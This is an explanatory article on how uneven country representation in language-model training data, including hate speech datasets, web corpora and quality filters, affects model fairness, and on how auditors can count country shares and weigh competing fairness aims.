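# Uneven country representation in language training data: measuring its effect on models and correcting it

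## What uneven country representation is, and why it is a fairness question

Language models learn from large collections of text in which a few countries are far more heavily represented than the rest. This uneven country representation matters because the meaning of a word, or the right answer to a question, can differ between countries. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hate speech datasets, gives the example of "Paki", which is a neutral abbreviation for Pakistani in Pakistan but a racial slur in the United Kingdom. A moderation system that learned almost entirely from British posts will tend to flag a harmless post from Lahore that uses the word. Systems also miss a country's own insults when those insults are too rare in the training text.

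Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found both mistakes in Perspective API, a public service that scores comments for toxicity between 0 and 1. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" 0.17. A Hindi obscenity scored 0.10 in a sentence where its English counterpart scored 0.97. The researchers had no access to the service's training data, so the link to country representation is an inference, though a likely one. (The service itself closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

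### How a model learns from samples

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to a text, such as hateful or not hateful. To build one, developers collect posts and have people label them. The model gives each post a score, a formula called the loss measures how far that score is from the human label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. After many rounds, words that often appeared in posts labeled "hateful" raise the score. This procedure does not distinguish words that are hateful everywhere from words that were hateful only in the collected posts.

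A generator is a model that writes text. It learns by repeatedly guessing the next word of existing text and being adjusted after each guess, so what it learns depends on whose text it is. The models in *Regionalized models for Spanish language variations based on Twitter* (2021) fill in missing words rather than continue a text, but they learn from the same kind of guessing, and each was trained on a different country's tweets. For a Spanish sentence meaning "the ___ went up in price", the Argentine model's first guesses were "dólar" and "bondi", a local word for a bus. The Mexican model's first guess was "cel", short for "celular" (mobile phone), and the Venezuelan model's was "internet", with cheese and bread further down the list. If one model were trained on all these tweets and nine in ten were Mexican, its guesses would mostly be the Mexican ones.

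Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from very large collections. Post-training later uses instructions, preferences and reasoning examples. Many classifiers start from a pretrained model and are then trained briefly on labelled posts. Each stage has its own mix of countries, and a fix at one stage may not correct the others. When Ghosh and colleagues trained their own classifier and then deleted every labelled post containing one of its problem words, four of their five bias measures got slightly worse. They suspect that the bias came from the pretrained model.

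The country share (or allocation) of a country, written α, is the fraction of training samples that come from it or are about it. If L₁ is the model's average loss on samples from country 1, L₂ on samples from country 2, and so on, then the quantity that training reduces is

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + αₖLₖ

A country with 95% of the training samples has 95% of the weight in the loss. Developers can change this in several ways. Reweighting makes some samples count more than others. Resampling shows the model some samples more often or leaves others out. Stratified sampling happens earlier, when they divide the available data by country and draw a set number of samples from each.

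A model can work well for a country that has only a small share of its training data. Where two countries use words the same way, the one with less data benefits from the other's samples. A tiny share of an enormous pretraining collection can also be a lot of text, which may be why general-purpose models sometimes do better than expected. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Mixtral caught some Argentine insults, including slang, that a classifier tuned to that dialect had missed. Those examples come from a list of the classifier's misses, so they don't show that the general-purpose models were better overall.

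### Authors, subjects, annotators and makers

Suppose someone in Toronto writes a post about an election in Ghana, and a crowdworker in Venezuela labels it for a research group in Germany. That one sample involves four countries: the writer's, the one discussed, the labeler's, and the research group's. A dataset can represent countries unevenly in each of these roles, and the imbalance can differ from one role to another.

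The author's country mostly affects vocabulary, and the subject's country affects which facts and names the model is trained on. Annotators, the people who label the samples, decide what counts as an insult. Tonneau and colleagues report that 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled one dataset of English tweets were from Venezuela. This may have caused errors, but it is usually impossible to check because none of the English datasets in the survey documented the origin of both the posts and the annotators. For Spanish and Arabic, about two thirds of the datasets documented both and showed at least a partial match between the two.

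A dataset's makers choose its sources and search words. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of over 13,000 dataset records, distinguishes the makers' country from the represented country, the one whose people or life a dataset records. The two often differ. Of the 55 records that represent Egypt and have information on their makers, about 11% involved an Egyptian institution, compared with 75% for China. Where datasets are made is therefore a poor guide to whom they cover. Work from abroad isn't necessarily worse, since it can come from collaborations or from researchers in the diaspora.

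Telling a model which country to judge for may not solve this problem. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) tested GPT-4 against labels from five English-speaking countries. Adding "in Australia" or another country name to the question changed the predictions by only 6.5–8%. Newer models may respond better, but a country's name adds no information about what people there find hateful.

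### Country, language and culture

Dataset makers record a text's language far more often than its country, so language often serves as a proxy for country. This sometimes works. Basque and Icelandic each point to a fairly specific setting, and 89% of the Chinese-language records in AtlasNLP whose represented country is known are about China.

Spanish is a much worse guide to country. In another example from Tonneau and colleagues, the verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador. Laws also differ between Spanish-speaking countries. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a test built from exam questions in 91 languages and 86 countries, has a separate category for questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as those about speed limits and voting ages. A model can understand a Bolivian driver's question in Spanish and still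 get it wrong by giving Spain's speed limit. English has the same problem, because both uses of "Paki" occur in English text and a dataset's language label doesn't show which one applies.

A model may answer a question badly because of the language it is written in or the country it is about, and separating the two effects requires varying each independently. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics, posing each question about Nigeria, the UK and the US, in English and in four languages spoken in Nigeria. In English, the models averaged 49–50% correct on the UK and the US and 20% on Nigeria. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22–24 points on the British and American ones. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian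 language recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. For these facts, the country therefore mattered more than the language, and better Yorùbá alone would not close the gap between Nigeria and the other two countries.

It is less clear how far this generalizes. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single survey report, and an earlier test of everyday African culture found that language was the bigger obstacle. The amount of online text about a country also doesn't fully explain the results. The models' scores for the US and the UK were within a point of each other, although far more online text is about the US. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the form of the data matters, because official statistics are in tables in PDF reports, while pretraining text is mostly prose.

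Country is also an imperfect stand-in for culture. Ghosh and colleagues asked people in India which words were offensive, and warned that their raters probably over-represented the middle class, upper castes and a few states with technology hubs. A large share of a dataset could come from Nigeria and still contain almost nothing about hatred of the Fulani, an ethnic group and major target of online abuse there. Emigrants and their children often mix two cultures and fit neither country's label.

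Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, go further. They compare culture to a fractal, which shows new detail at every scale, and argue that reducing it to nationality or a list of facts produces static stereotypes. They think more data would not fix this unless developers first specify which cultural context a model should reflect. This seems right as an objection to the claim that a dataset with the correct country shares captures "Nigerian culture". It is less of a problem when researchers use countries only as units for counting samples and errors, because laws and official statistics follow borders, and dataset makers can often record where a post came from.

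### How a good average hides a bad result

Suppose a company tests a hate speech classifier on 9,500 posts from country A and 500 from country B, the same proportions as in its training data. The classifier gets 380 of A's posts wrong (4%) and 150 of B's (30%). Its overall error rate is 5.3%, which looks fine despite the high error rate in B.

The worst-country error, the error for the country on which the model does worst, is 30%. The country gap, the difference in error between countries on a comparable test, is 26 percentage points. The average error barely reflects either measure, since halving B's error to 15% would lower the average by less than one point, to 4.55%.

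The test data has the same imbalance as the training data, which is part of the problem. Countries can instead be weighted by their share, γ, of a reference population, the group the dataset is compared with, such as all users of a product or all speakers of a language. Suppose 20% of the company's users live in B. Then B's representation ratio, its share of the data divided by its share of users, is α/γ = 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, so B has a quarter of the share it would have if the data matched the users. The same classifier's average error, weighted by users, is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%.

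The same masking occurs in real tests. Romanou and colleagues found that 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance on 13.6% of regional questions in either English or the original language. In a few countries, the share was above 30%. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares.

### Fairness aims that conflict

People in B get less protection from abuse and lose more harmless posts, while most of the benefit of a low average goes to people in A. Whether that is acceptable is a question about fairness, and there are several defensible answers. Suppose the company can choose among three versions of its classifier:

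| Version | Error in A | Error in B | Average, weighted by dataset (95/5) | Average, weighted by users (80/20) | Worst-country error | Country gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 4% | 30% | 5.3% | 9.2% | 30% | 26 points |
| Rebalanced | 8% | 12% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 12% | 4 points |
| Equalized | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 points |

Minimizing average error treats every mistake alike, wherever the person affected lives. The result still depends on how the countries are weighted, so the method is less impartial than it sounds. The unadjusted classifier has the lower average error if countries are weighted by their share of the dataset, but the rebalanced classifier does if they are weighted by their share of users. The two averages are equal when B has about 18% of the users. Below that share, the unadjusted classifier has the lower average error even though the rebalanced one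 is better for B. With the dataset's weights, a one-point gain in A offsets a 19-point loss in B.

Equal error is appealing because no country gets a second-class service, but in the last row it raises A's error by four points compared with the rebalanced version, and B gains nothing. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and objects that it adds avoidable harm only to achieve parity. The choice of which error to equalize also matters, because two countries can have the same overall error while one mostly suffers from missed abuse and the other from wrongly removed posts.

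The third aim, minimax fairness, is to make the result for the worst-off country as good as possible. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), which covers groups in general rather than countries specifically, shows that no group has a higher error under a minimax solution than under an equal-error solution. If every group has error g′ in the equal-error solution, then no group's error can exceed g′ in the minimax solution, because that solution makes the highest group error as low as possible. On error rates alone, there is therefore little reason to insist on strict equality when a minimax solution is available.

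If one country's posts are very hard to classify, its error sets the maximum, and reducing the errors for other countries does not improve the minimax objective. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) handles this by minimizing the highest error first, then the second highest among the solutions that remain, and so on. Another option is to require a minimum standard for every country, but *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that requiring the same fraction of every group to reach the minimum can lower that fraction in all of them.

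Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, faced the same choice for languages instead of countries. They favour the worst-off principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls, and observe that researchers usually choose between models without stating any fairness assumption. A team that trains on the data as it comes and reports a single average on a similar test set has still implicitly chosen to minimise average error, with each country weighted by its share of the dataset.

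## Counting the samples from each country

Most samples don't come with a country label, so an auditor has to infer the country from a phone's coordinates, a line in a user's profile, a web address, a place that the text mentions or a similar clue. Coordinates and profiles point to the author's country, while place names point to the country the text is about, so the auditor should first decide which to count.

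The usual procedure is to assign each sample to a country using the most direct signal, use a weaker one where that is missing, and count the sample as unknown if neither is good enough. The unknown samples often outnumber all the others combined, and assumptions about them can change the result more than errors in the rest of the count.

### Social media posts

A geotag is a location that a phone or computer attaches to a post, using satellite positioning or the device's internet (IP) address. It records where the device was, so a Kenyan on holiday in Spain counts as Spanish. A bigger problem is that few posts have geotags. *Where in the world are you?* (Graham, Hale and Gaffney, 2013) found location data on 0.7% of 19.6 million tweets from 2011, and *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) found coordinates on 1.24% of another sample. People who share their coordinates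 may also differ from everyone else in income, education or country.

The location field in a user's profile covers more people, but it is free text, and some users leave it blank or enter a fictional place such as "Neverland". *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (2019) examined 20 million users and found a recognizable place in the profiles of 36% of users without geotags and 56% of users with them.

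A profile location can be recognizable but wrong. Graham and colleagues took 1,000 users in each of four cities (Cairo, Montreal, San Diego and Tokyo) and ran their profile locations through two geocoders, programs that turn place names into coordinates. Only about 54% of the non-blank profiles led to the city the user had tweeted from. The researchers concluded that profile locations are not a useful proxy for device locations. This is too pessimistic for counting countries, because 21% of the failures they checked by hand were correct but broad answers, such as "Japan" for someone in Tokyo.

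Since November 2025, X (formerly Twitter) has shown on each profile the country or region from which the account seems to operate, inferred from its IP addresses over time. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) reports that this label covers far more users than the location field that users fill in, and is harder to falsify. The label can be wrong for people who use a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country, and users can choose to show only a region.

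Chuai and colleagues studied accounts that claimed to be in the United States. When the location label gave a different place, it was most often Nigeria, Canada, the United Kingdom, "Africa" or India. Counting posts by profile location therefore probably assigns some Nigerian and Indian posts to the US. It is unclear how many, because the researchers deliberately sampled equal numbers of matching and mismatched accounts, and some of the mismatches were probably people who had moved. The label also changed the data, since mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less after it appeared, and those in Africa posted 29.2% less.

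### Web pages

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, which have no user profile. One option is to identify a page's country from the country-code domain at the end of its web address, such as .in or .ca. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) states the assumption behind this method, that text from a .ca site originated in Canada. This assumption usually holds. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) checked 200 sites with the domains of eight countries and found that 191 belonged to the expected country.

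The exceptions are mostly domain endings that appeal to people in other countries. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) lists .tv, which belongs to Tuvalu but is popular with television sites, and .co, which belongs to Colombia but is mostly used by companies. Iceland's .is appears in many languages because of one religious site, bible.is.

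Such errors can survive in finished corpora. *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) lists 95 million words of French from Colombia, almost as many as from Morocco, and about twice as much Spanish from Timor-Leste as from the Dominican Republic. These numbers are implausible given where people speak French and Spanish, and misleading domains are the most likely explanation.

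Counting sites by country-code domain misses the many sites that don't use one, but country shares stay about right if the count misses the same proportion in every country. *The WebKurator.de Platform* (2026) located a large collection of German-language websites by the postal address in their legal notices. Germany had 85.6% of them, Austria 7.3% and Switzerland 5.2%. Only 52.3% of all the sites used .de, but .de made up 88% of those with one of the three countries' endings, close to Germany's 87% share of the three countries' sites by postal address. A domain count would therefore have missed more than a third of Germany's sites and still got its share about right, though this comparison is rough because the domain and address figures may not cover exactly the same sites.

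Counting samples by country domain doesn't work well for the United States, where most sites use .com instead of .us. For this reason, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) avoids building a list of popular US sites from the .us domain. Counting only .us sites badly understates the US, while treating every .com site as American overstates it. The HPLT researchers found that text in many African languages rarely comes from a country's own domain, so domain counts can understate African countries too.

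The location of the web server gives a country for almost every page with a known address. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up 175,000 random pages from C4, an English web corpus used to train the model T5, and found 51.3% on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%. The sample therefore had about 27 pages on servers in Nigeria, a country with tens of millions of English speakers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) did the same for 100,000 addresses from each of five corpora. Most pages were again on US servers, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries.

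Both studies warn that many sites use servers abroad. A Lagos newspaper on a server in Virginia counts as American, so the Nigerian figure is probably too low, perhaps by a lot. Web addresses can also be misleading about where a text comes from. The largest source in C4 is patents.google.com, and more than a tenth of C4's patents come from offices that require a language other than English. Google translates such patents by machine, so a Japanese patent can enter the corpus as English text from an American company's .com site.

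It is much better to record the country during collection. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models on an English-language news corpus that records a country for every article, so the documents could be counted by continent. The corpus had about 4 million documents from Africa, 10 million from the Americas, 7.5 million from Asia and 5.6 million from Europe. Africa's 15% share can't be generalized to general web crawls, because this corpus contains only news.

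### Places named in the text

Auditors look for place names to count which countries texts are about, rather than where their authors are from. This works only for texts that name a place, and the names are often ambiguous. "Buffalo" may be an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on image captions, which are shorter and messier than most text in language-model corpora.

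One test used about 57,000 captions with place names from all over the world. Simple matching against a list of places found 80% of the correct countries, but only 24% of its answers were right. The audit instead used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the place names, looked these up in a geographic database, and let the model pick the country. This method found 91% of the countries, and 97% of its answers were right. Simple matching was even less reliable on sentences about ten countries with low GDP, including Botswana and Yemen, which are the kind of country that an audit of underrepresentation is meant to find. Only 13% of its answers were right on these sentences, against 95% for the language-model method.

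Basu and colleagues used the better method to examine English captions for 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three large datasets. The US, the UK and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the samples, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In the Spanish captions of one of these datasets, South America's share was 26.4%. Similar counts exist for CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, and for post-training data.

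Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched five image–text resources for country names, nationalities and selected cities. The US came first in four of them and Iceland in the fifth. A result as odd as Iceland's is a reason to read the captions, since one source that repeats a phrase many times can push a country to the top.

### Dataset papers

Labeled datasets often come with a paper, which may state where the data is from. For AtlasNLP, Nwatu and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research papers on language technology. They narrowed almost 120,000 entries to about 20,000 papers that seemed to propose a dataset, then used a language model to extract each dataset's details with supporting quotations. When people checked 400 of the results, they judged the country wrong in 187. The model had often inferred the country from the authors' university,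 the language or a passing mention. For example, it assigned one dataset to the United States because its makers worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the participants only as native English speakers.

The researchers tightened their rules and reprocessed everything, which removed 177 of the 187 errors from the main count. They now call a country "explicit" if the paper directly connects it to the dataset's content, participants or sources, and "inferred" if the evidence is indirect but specific, such as Egyptian Arabic for Egypt. They leave everything else unattributed and never label a country explicit based on language alone. Auditors could usefully apply the same grades to posts and web pages.

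The final collection has 13,462 dataset records. Only 2,447 of them (18.2%) have an explicit country, and adding inferred countries raises the share to 26.0%. Because a dataset can cover several countries, the explicit records yield 4,421 links between a record and a country. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36.4% of these links, while 39 of 197 countries have none and another 82 have one to ten. Nwatu and colleagues also paired every country with each of 30 tasks, such as translation and question answering, and found no explicit record for 79.2% of the pairs.

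They warn that a zero means only that this archive documents no coverage of a country, and that a dataset may still exist. They also built a collection of 1,480 entries by hand from the archive and other sources, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. That collection has explicit evidence for 192 of the 197 countries, so at least 34 of the 39 countries with a zero do have a dataset somewhere.

The automatic method also misses countries that human curators find. Among datasets in both collections, the curators found an explicit country for 181, and the automatic method found one for only 87 of these. When it did name a country, it was right 94.7% of the time. English-speaking countries, rich and poor, are probably undercounted most, since 70.7% of the unattributed records include English, compared with 49.9% of those with an explicit country. Each dataset also counts equally, whether it has 500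 sentences or a million.

AtlasNLP lists the makers' countries for 98.2% of records, but these can't substitute for the countries the data represents. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, most records come from institutions elsewhere. Nigerian institutions took part in only 22% of the records about Nigeria, Russian institutions in 14% of those about Russia, and US institutions in 60% of those about the United States. US institutions also make many datasets about other countries. Only about a quarter of the links between US producers and represented countries are to the US itself.

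### An audit of hate speech datasets

In their survey of hate speech datasets, Tonneau and colleagues located the users who posted individual tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish. They used the 19 Twitter datasets (out of 32) for which they could obtain tweet identifiers. If a tweet had a geotag, they took the country from it. Otherwise they ran the user's profile location through Google's geocoder.

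The geocoder found a country for 59% of the distinct profile locations in English, 71% in Arabic and 66% in Spanish. A researcher then checked 50 of these matches per language and judged 92% correct in English, 94% in Arabic and 96% in Spanish. With only 50 cases, a result of 92% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 81% to 97%. The check compared the geocoder's answer with the profile text, so it could not detect users who had moved or made up a location. A person could have placed 12–16% of the locations that the geocoder missed, such as flag emojis and "Down Under" for Australia.

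Of 155,974 English tweets with identifiers, the researchers retrieved location data for 64,057 and identified a country for 50,116. Those 50,116 tweets make up only 8% of all posts in the English datasets they surveyed. The share was 52% for Arabic and 27% for Spanish.

They compared the located authors with three reference populations. For Twitter users, they took everyone who posted during 24 hours in September 2022. For all social media users, they used the audience figures that Facebook and Instagram give to advertisers. The broadest population was all speakers of the language, though for Arabic and Spanish they had figures only for native speakers. The table lists the countries that are overrepresented and underrepresented relative to social media users and speakers.

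| Language | Main countries in the data | Overrepresented | Underrepresented | Correlation with Twitter users' countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | US, UK | US, UK, Australia, Canada | India, Nigeria, Pakistan | 0.99 |
| Arabic | Jordan | Jordan, and to a lesser extent Saudi Arabia and Kuwait | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq | 0.21 |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru | 0.43 |

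The correlation of 0.99 suggests that English datasets mostly inherit Twitter's own imbalance. But if one country is far ahead of the others both in the datasets and on Twitter as a whole, the correlation will be close to 1 even when the shares differ a good deal. Tonneau and colleagues did find large gaps between the two.

In Arabic and Spanish the imbalance was largely deliberate. One dataset of 403,688 tweets from users in Jordan's main cities accounts for about 84% of all Arabic posts in the survey. Chile's share comes largely from a dataset built by searching for Chilean insults. Such datasets become a problem only when someone pools them and treats the result as "Arabic" or "Spanish". The makers of English datasets almost never mentioned a country focus, so users have no warning that the data may favor one country.

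### From counts to representation ratios

In an invented example, a company has a dataset of 10,000 English posts for its hate speech classifier. Auditors identify the country of 3,200 posts, or 32%, the same share that Tonneau and colleagues identified for English tweets with identifiers. The reference population is the company's users, and γ is each country's share of them.

| Country | Posts | γ | Ratio if unknown posts resemble known ones | Ratio if US and UK posts are easier to locate | Ratio if unknown posts match the users | Lowest and highest possible ratio |
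|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,080 | 40% | 1.63 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.52–2.22 |
| United Kingdom | 480 | 10% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.48–7.28 |
| India | 160 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.06–2.78 |
| Nigeria | 32 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.06–13.66 |
| Other countries | 448 | 20% | 0.70 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 0.22–3.62 |
| Unknown | 6,800 | – | – | – | – | – |

The simplest approach is to drop the posts whose country is unknown, which amounts to assuming that they have the same mix of countries as the rest. India then has a country share of α = 160/3,200 = 5% and a representation ratio of α/γ = 0.05/0.25 = 0.20.

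But if the audit can locate 40% of American and British posts and only about 18% of the others, perhaps because the geocoder handles American and British place names better, India's 160 located posts stand for about 900. Its share of the dataset is then 9%, and its ratio is 0.36. If the unknown posts instead have the same country mix as the company's users, a quarter of them (1,700) are Indian. India's share is then (160 + 1,700)/10,000 = 18.6%, and its ratio is 0.74. India and Nigeria are underrepresented in all three cases, but the amount varies widely. The other countries, taken together, switch from underrepresented to overrepresented.

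The last column shows the range of possible ratios for each country, wherever the unknown posts come from. The lowest ratio applies if none of them come from that country, and the highest applies if all of them do. Every range includes 1, so the counts alone don't prove that any country is overrepresented or underrepresented. The 6,800 unknown posts are clearly not all Nigerian, but ruling out less extreme possibilities requires evidence about where they come from.

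A smaller unknown row could settle the matter. If *a* is a country's share of the located posts and *u* the unknown fraction of the dataset, the country is certainly underrepresented when

u < (γ − a) / (1 − a)

For India this is 0.20/0.95, or about 21%. For Nigeria it is only 4%, because a few hundred extra posts would bring the country up to its small share of users.

A common mistake is to divide a country's located posts by the whole dataset. India's share would then be 160/10,000 = 1.6%, which gives the lowest ratio in India's range. The US, with a ratio of 0.52, would also appear underrepresented.

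Checking a random sample of the unknown posts by hand can narrow the range with little effort. Suppose people read 400 of them, along with the authors' other posts, and find that 40 are from India, which is 10%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. India would then have roughly 840 posts in the full dataset and a ratio of 0.34, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.42. Readers won't be able to identify the country for some posts either, and these should stay in the unknown row.

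The ratio depends just as much on the reference population. Company records may give the users' countries directly. Dunn and Adams estimate a language's online population in each country by multiplying the country's population by its rate of internet access and by the language's share of the country's online text. This gives more weight to countries with more internet access, whereas counting all speakers includes people who have never been online. If India had 10% of the reference population instead of 25%, the same 160 posts would give it a ratio of 0.50 instead of 0.20, again excluding posts whose country is unknown.

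## How filtering and post-training change a country's share

Developers discard much of the text they collect before they train a model on it, and they often discard more from some countries than from others. After a filtering step, a country's share is

α′ = α × r / R

where r is the fraction of the country's samples that remain and R is the fraction of all samples that remain. Suppose 8% of the pages in a collection are from India, and a filter keeps 20% of the Indian pages and 25% of all pages. India's share falls to 8% × 20/25 = 6.4%. Three such filters in a row would lower it to 4.1%. The representation ratio falls in the same proportion, because the reference population stays the same.

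A filter that keeps almost everything can't change the shares much. If a filter removes 10% of Indian pages and 5% of all pages, an Indian page is twice as likely to be removed as the average page, but India's share only falls from 8% to 7.6%. Filters that keep a small fraction of the text can reduce a country's share far more.

### Language identification

Developers usually identify a page's language early in filtering. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a similar corpus, lists the steps behind FineWeb, a large English web corpus. The FineWeb pipeline extracts the text of each page, removes addresses on a list of adult sites, and then removes pages with an English score below 0.65. Most quality rules come later, so they apply only to pages that pass the language test.

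A language identifier is a small classifier that scores how likely a text is to be in each language. Developers usually run it on a whole page. If a Hong Kong company describes its products in English and repeats the description in Chinese, the Chinese half lowers the page's English score, and the filter may discard the whole page, including the English half. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found many such pages among those with low English scores. It also found pages entirely in English that scored low because they named products, people or places outside the English-speaking world.

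### Quality filters

Some quality filters are simple rules. The rules for Gopher, a 2021 language model, require a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, limit repeated phrases, and require at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with". In the sample Lucy and colleagues tested, 20% of pages failed the length rule, 13% the repetition rules and 10% the common-word rule. Pages made up mostly of pictures or product names often fail.

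*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which very common words must make up at least 8% of a page. A page that alternates between two languages has fewer common words from either one, so this rule probably removes more mixed-language text.

Other filters are classifiers. Developers choose text they consider good, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users link to, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. A well-written page can score low because its topic is rare in the chosen text. Lucy and colleagues found that news sites scored high on classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia, while pages about cleaning services and home repairs scored low. This affects countries differently because their websites cover different topics. In the study, 29.2% of East Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about manufacturing and equipment.

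A newer method is to have a language model rate the educational value of some pages, then train a small classifier on those ratings. FineWeb-Edu applies such a classifier to FineWeb. According to *GneissWeb*, raising the minimum score from 2 to 3 reduces the filtered dataset from 5.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion.

Developers have good reasons to filter. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a model did better after further training on filtered Romanian text than on unfiltered text. The choice of filter also matters. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that training on FineWeb-Edu led to higher scores on exam-style tests, while training on DCLM, a filtered corpus with more conversational text, led to higher scores on tests of common sense. Neither comparison measured performance by country.

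### Removal rates by region

Lucy and colleagues used websites' descriptions of themselves to find out whose text the filters remove. From Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they took 10.3 million sites with an "about" page. A program found the place names on each page, and the researchers assigned the site to the country named most often there. This method identified a country for 63.2% of the sites, while country-code domains identified one for 10.4%. When the researchers checked 200 "about" pages by hand, roughly 79% of the sites assigned to a country were from or based in it.

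They then tested ten filters on one other page from each site: four language identifiers, Gopher's rules and five model-based quality filters. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, 30% from Southern Asia, and 29% from each of South-eastern Asia, Western Asia and Northern Africa. The lowest rate was 26%, for Northern America, Northern and Western Europe, and Central Asia.

These differences are modest. Eastern Asia keeps 69% of its pages and Northern America 74%, so the ratio between their shares changes by about 7%. One language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, but it removed only 5.2% of pages overall. If Northern Europe lost 5% of its pages and Eastern Asia 12%, the ratio between their shares would also change by about 7%.

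Topics explain only part of the pattern. With topic, page length and several other factors held constant, Asian pages still had the lowest English scores of any continent on all four language identifiers. The quality filters were less consistent, and the one trained only on Wikipedia gave African pages slightly lower scores than Asian ones. The researchers found no clear link between a country's scores and its GDP.

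Any one of these filters therefore explains little of the large gap between the amounts of, say, American and Nigerian text in web corpora. But the study probably understates the total effect, because it tested each filter separately, whereas developers combine them. It also included only pages with an English score above 0.5, which would have excluded many mixed-language pages before the test began.

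### Stricter and newer filters

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined a stricter filter, applied to 12.8 million captioned images from DataComp, a public benchmark for building datasets. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches its image, and keeps the best-scoring 30%.

In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English. About 48% of the English captions passed the filter, compared with about 20% of the others, so English rose to about 57% of the filtered data. Most of the country domains with the lowest pass rates were non-Western. When the researchers looked only at English captions, the gaps between countries were smaller and sometimes disappeared. Language therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, which fits with CLIP having been trained on English captions. The researchers could not rule out that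 captions on websites in some countries are also less accurate.

The best evidence on current text filters concerns dialects within the United States. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. Its software classified about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, about a thirtieth of the share. The software made many mistakes, so these percentages are rough. An auditor could use the same method to compare Nigerian and British English.

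In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of the sampled sentences that mention Central Americans, while two classifiers for toxic or abusive text flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. The sample contained only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so these percentages are not ordinary removal rates. A few adult sites with repetitive text could also have produced the 99.3% figure. But the difference between the filters suggests that auditors should test the exact filter they plan to use.

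Some developers now adjust filters to each language. *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that, with some of the settings considered, a single filter would have removed over 75% of the data in at least one language. Adjusting filters by language helps languages with long words or unusual punctuation, but text from Spain and Bolivia is still filtered with the same Spanish thresholds. The effect of filtering can also vary widely within a country. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filters trained on Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit tend to favor text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

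### Cultural content in post-training data

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) compares pretraining data with post-training data. A language model tagged 5.6 million samples from several training stages, recording whether each sample had cultural content, such as customs, values or stereotypes, and which country it concerned.

| Dataset | Type of data | Samples tagged | Cultural content |
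|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining text | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning examples | 110,000 | 0.8% |
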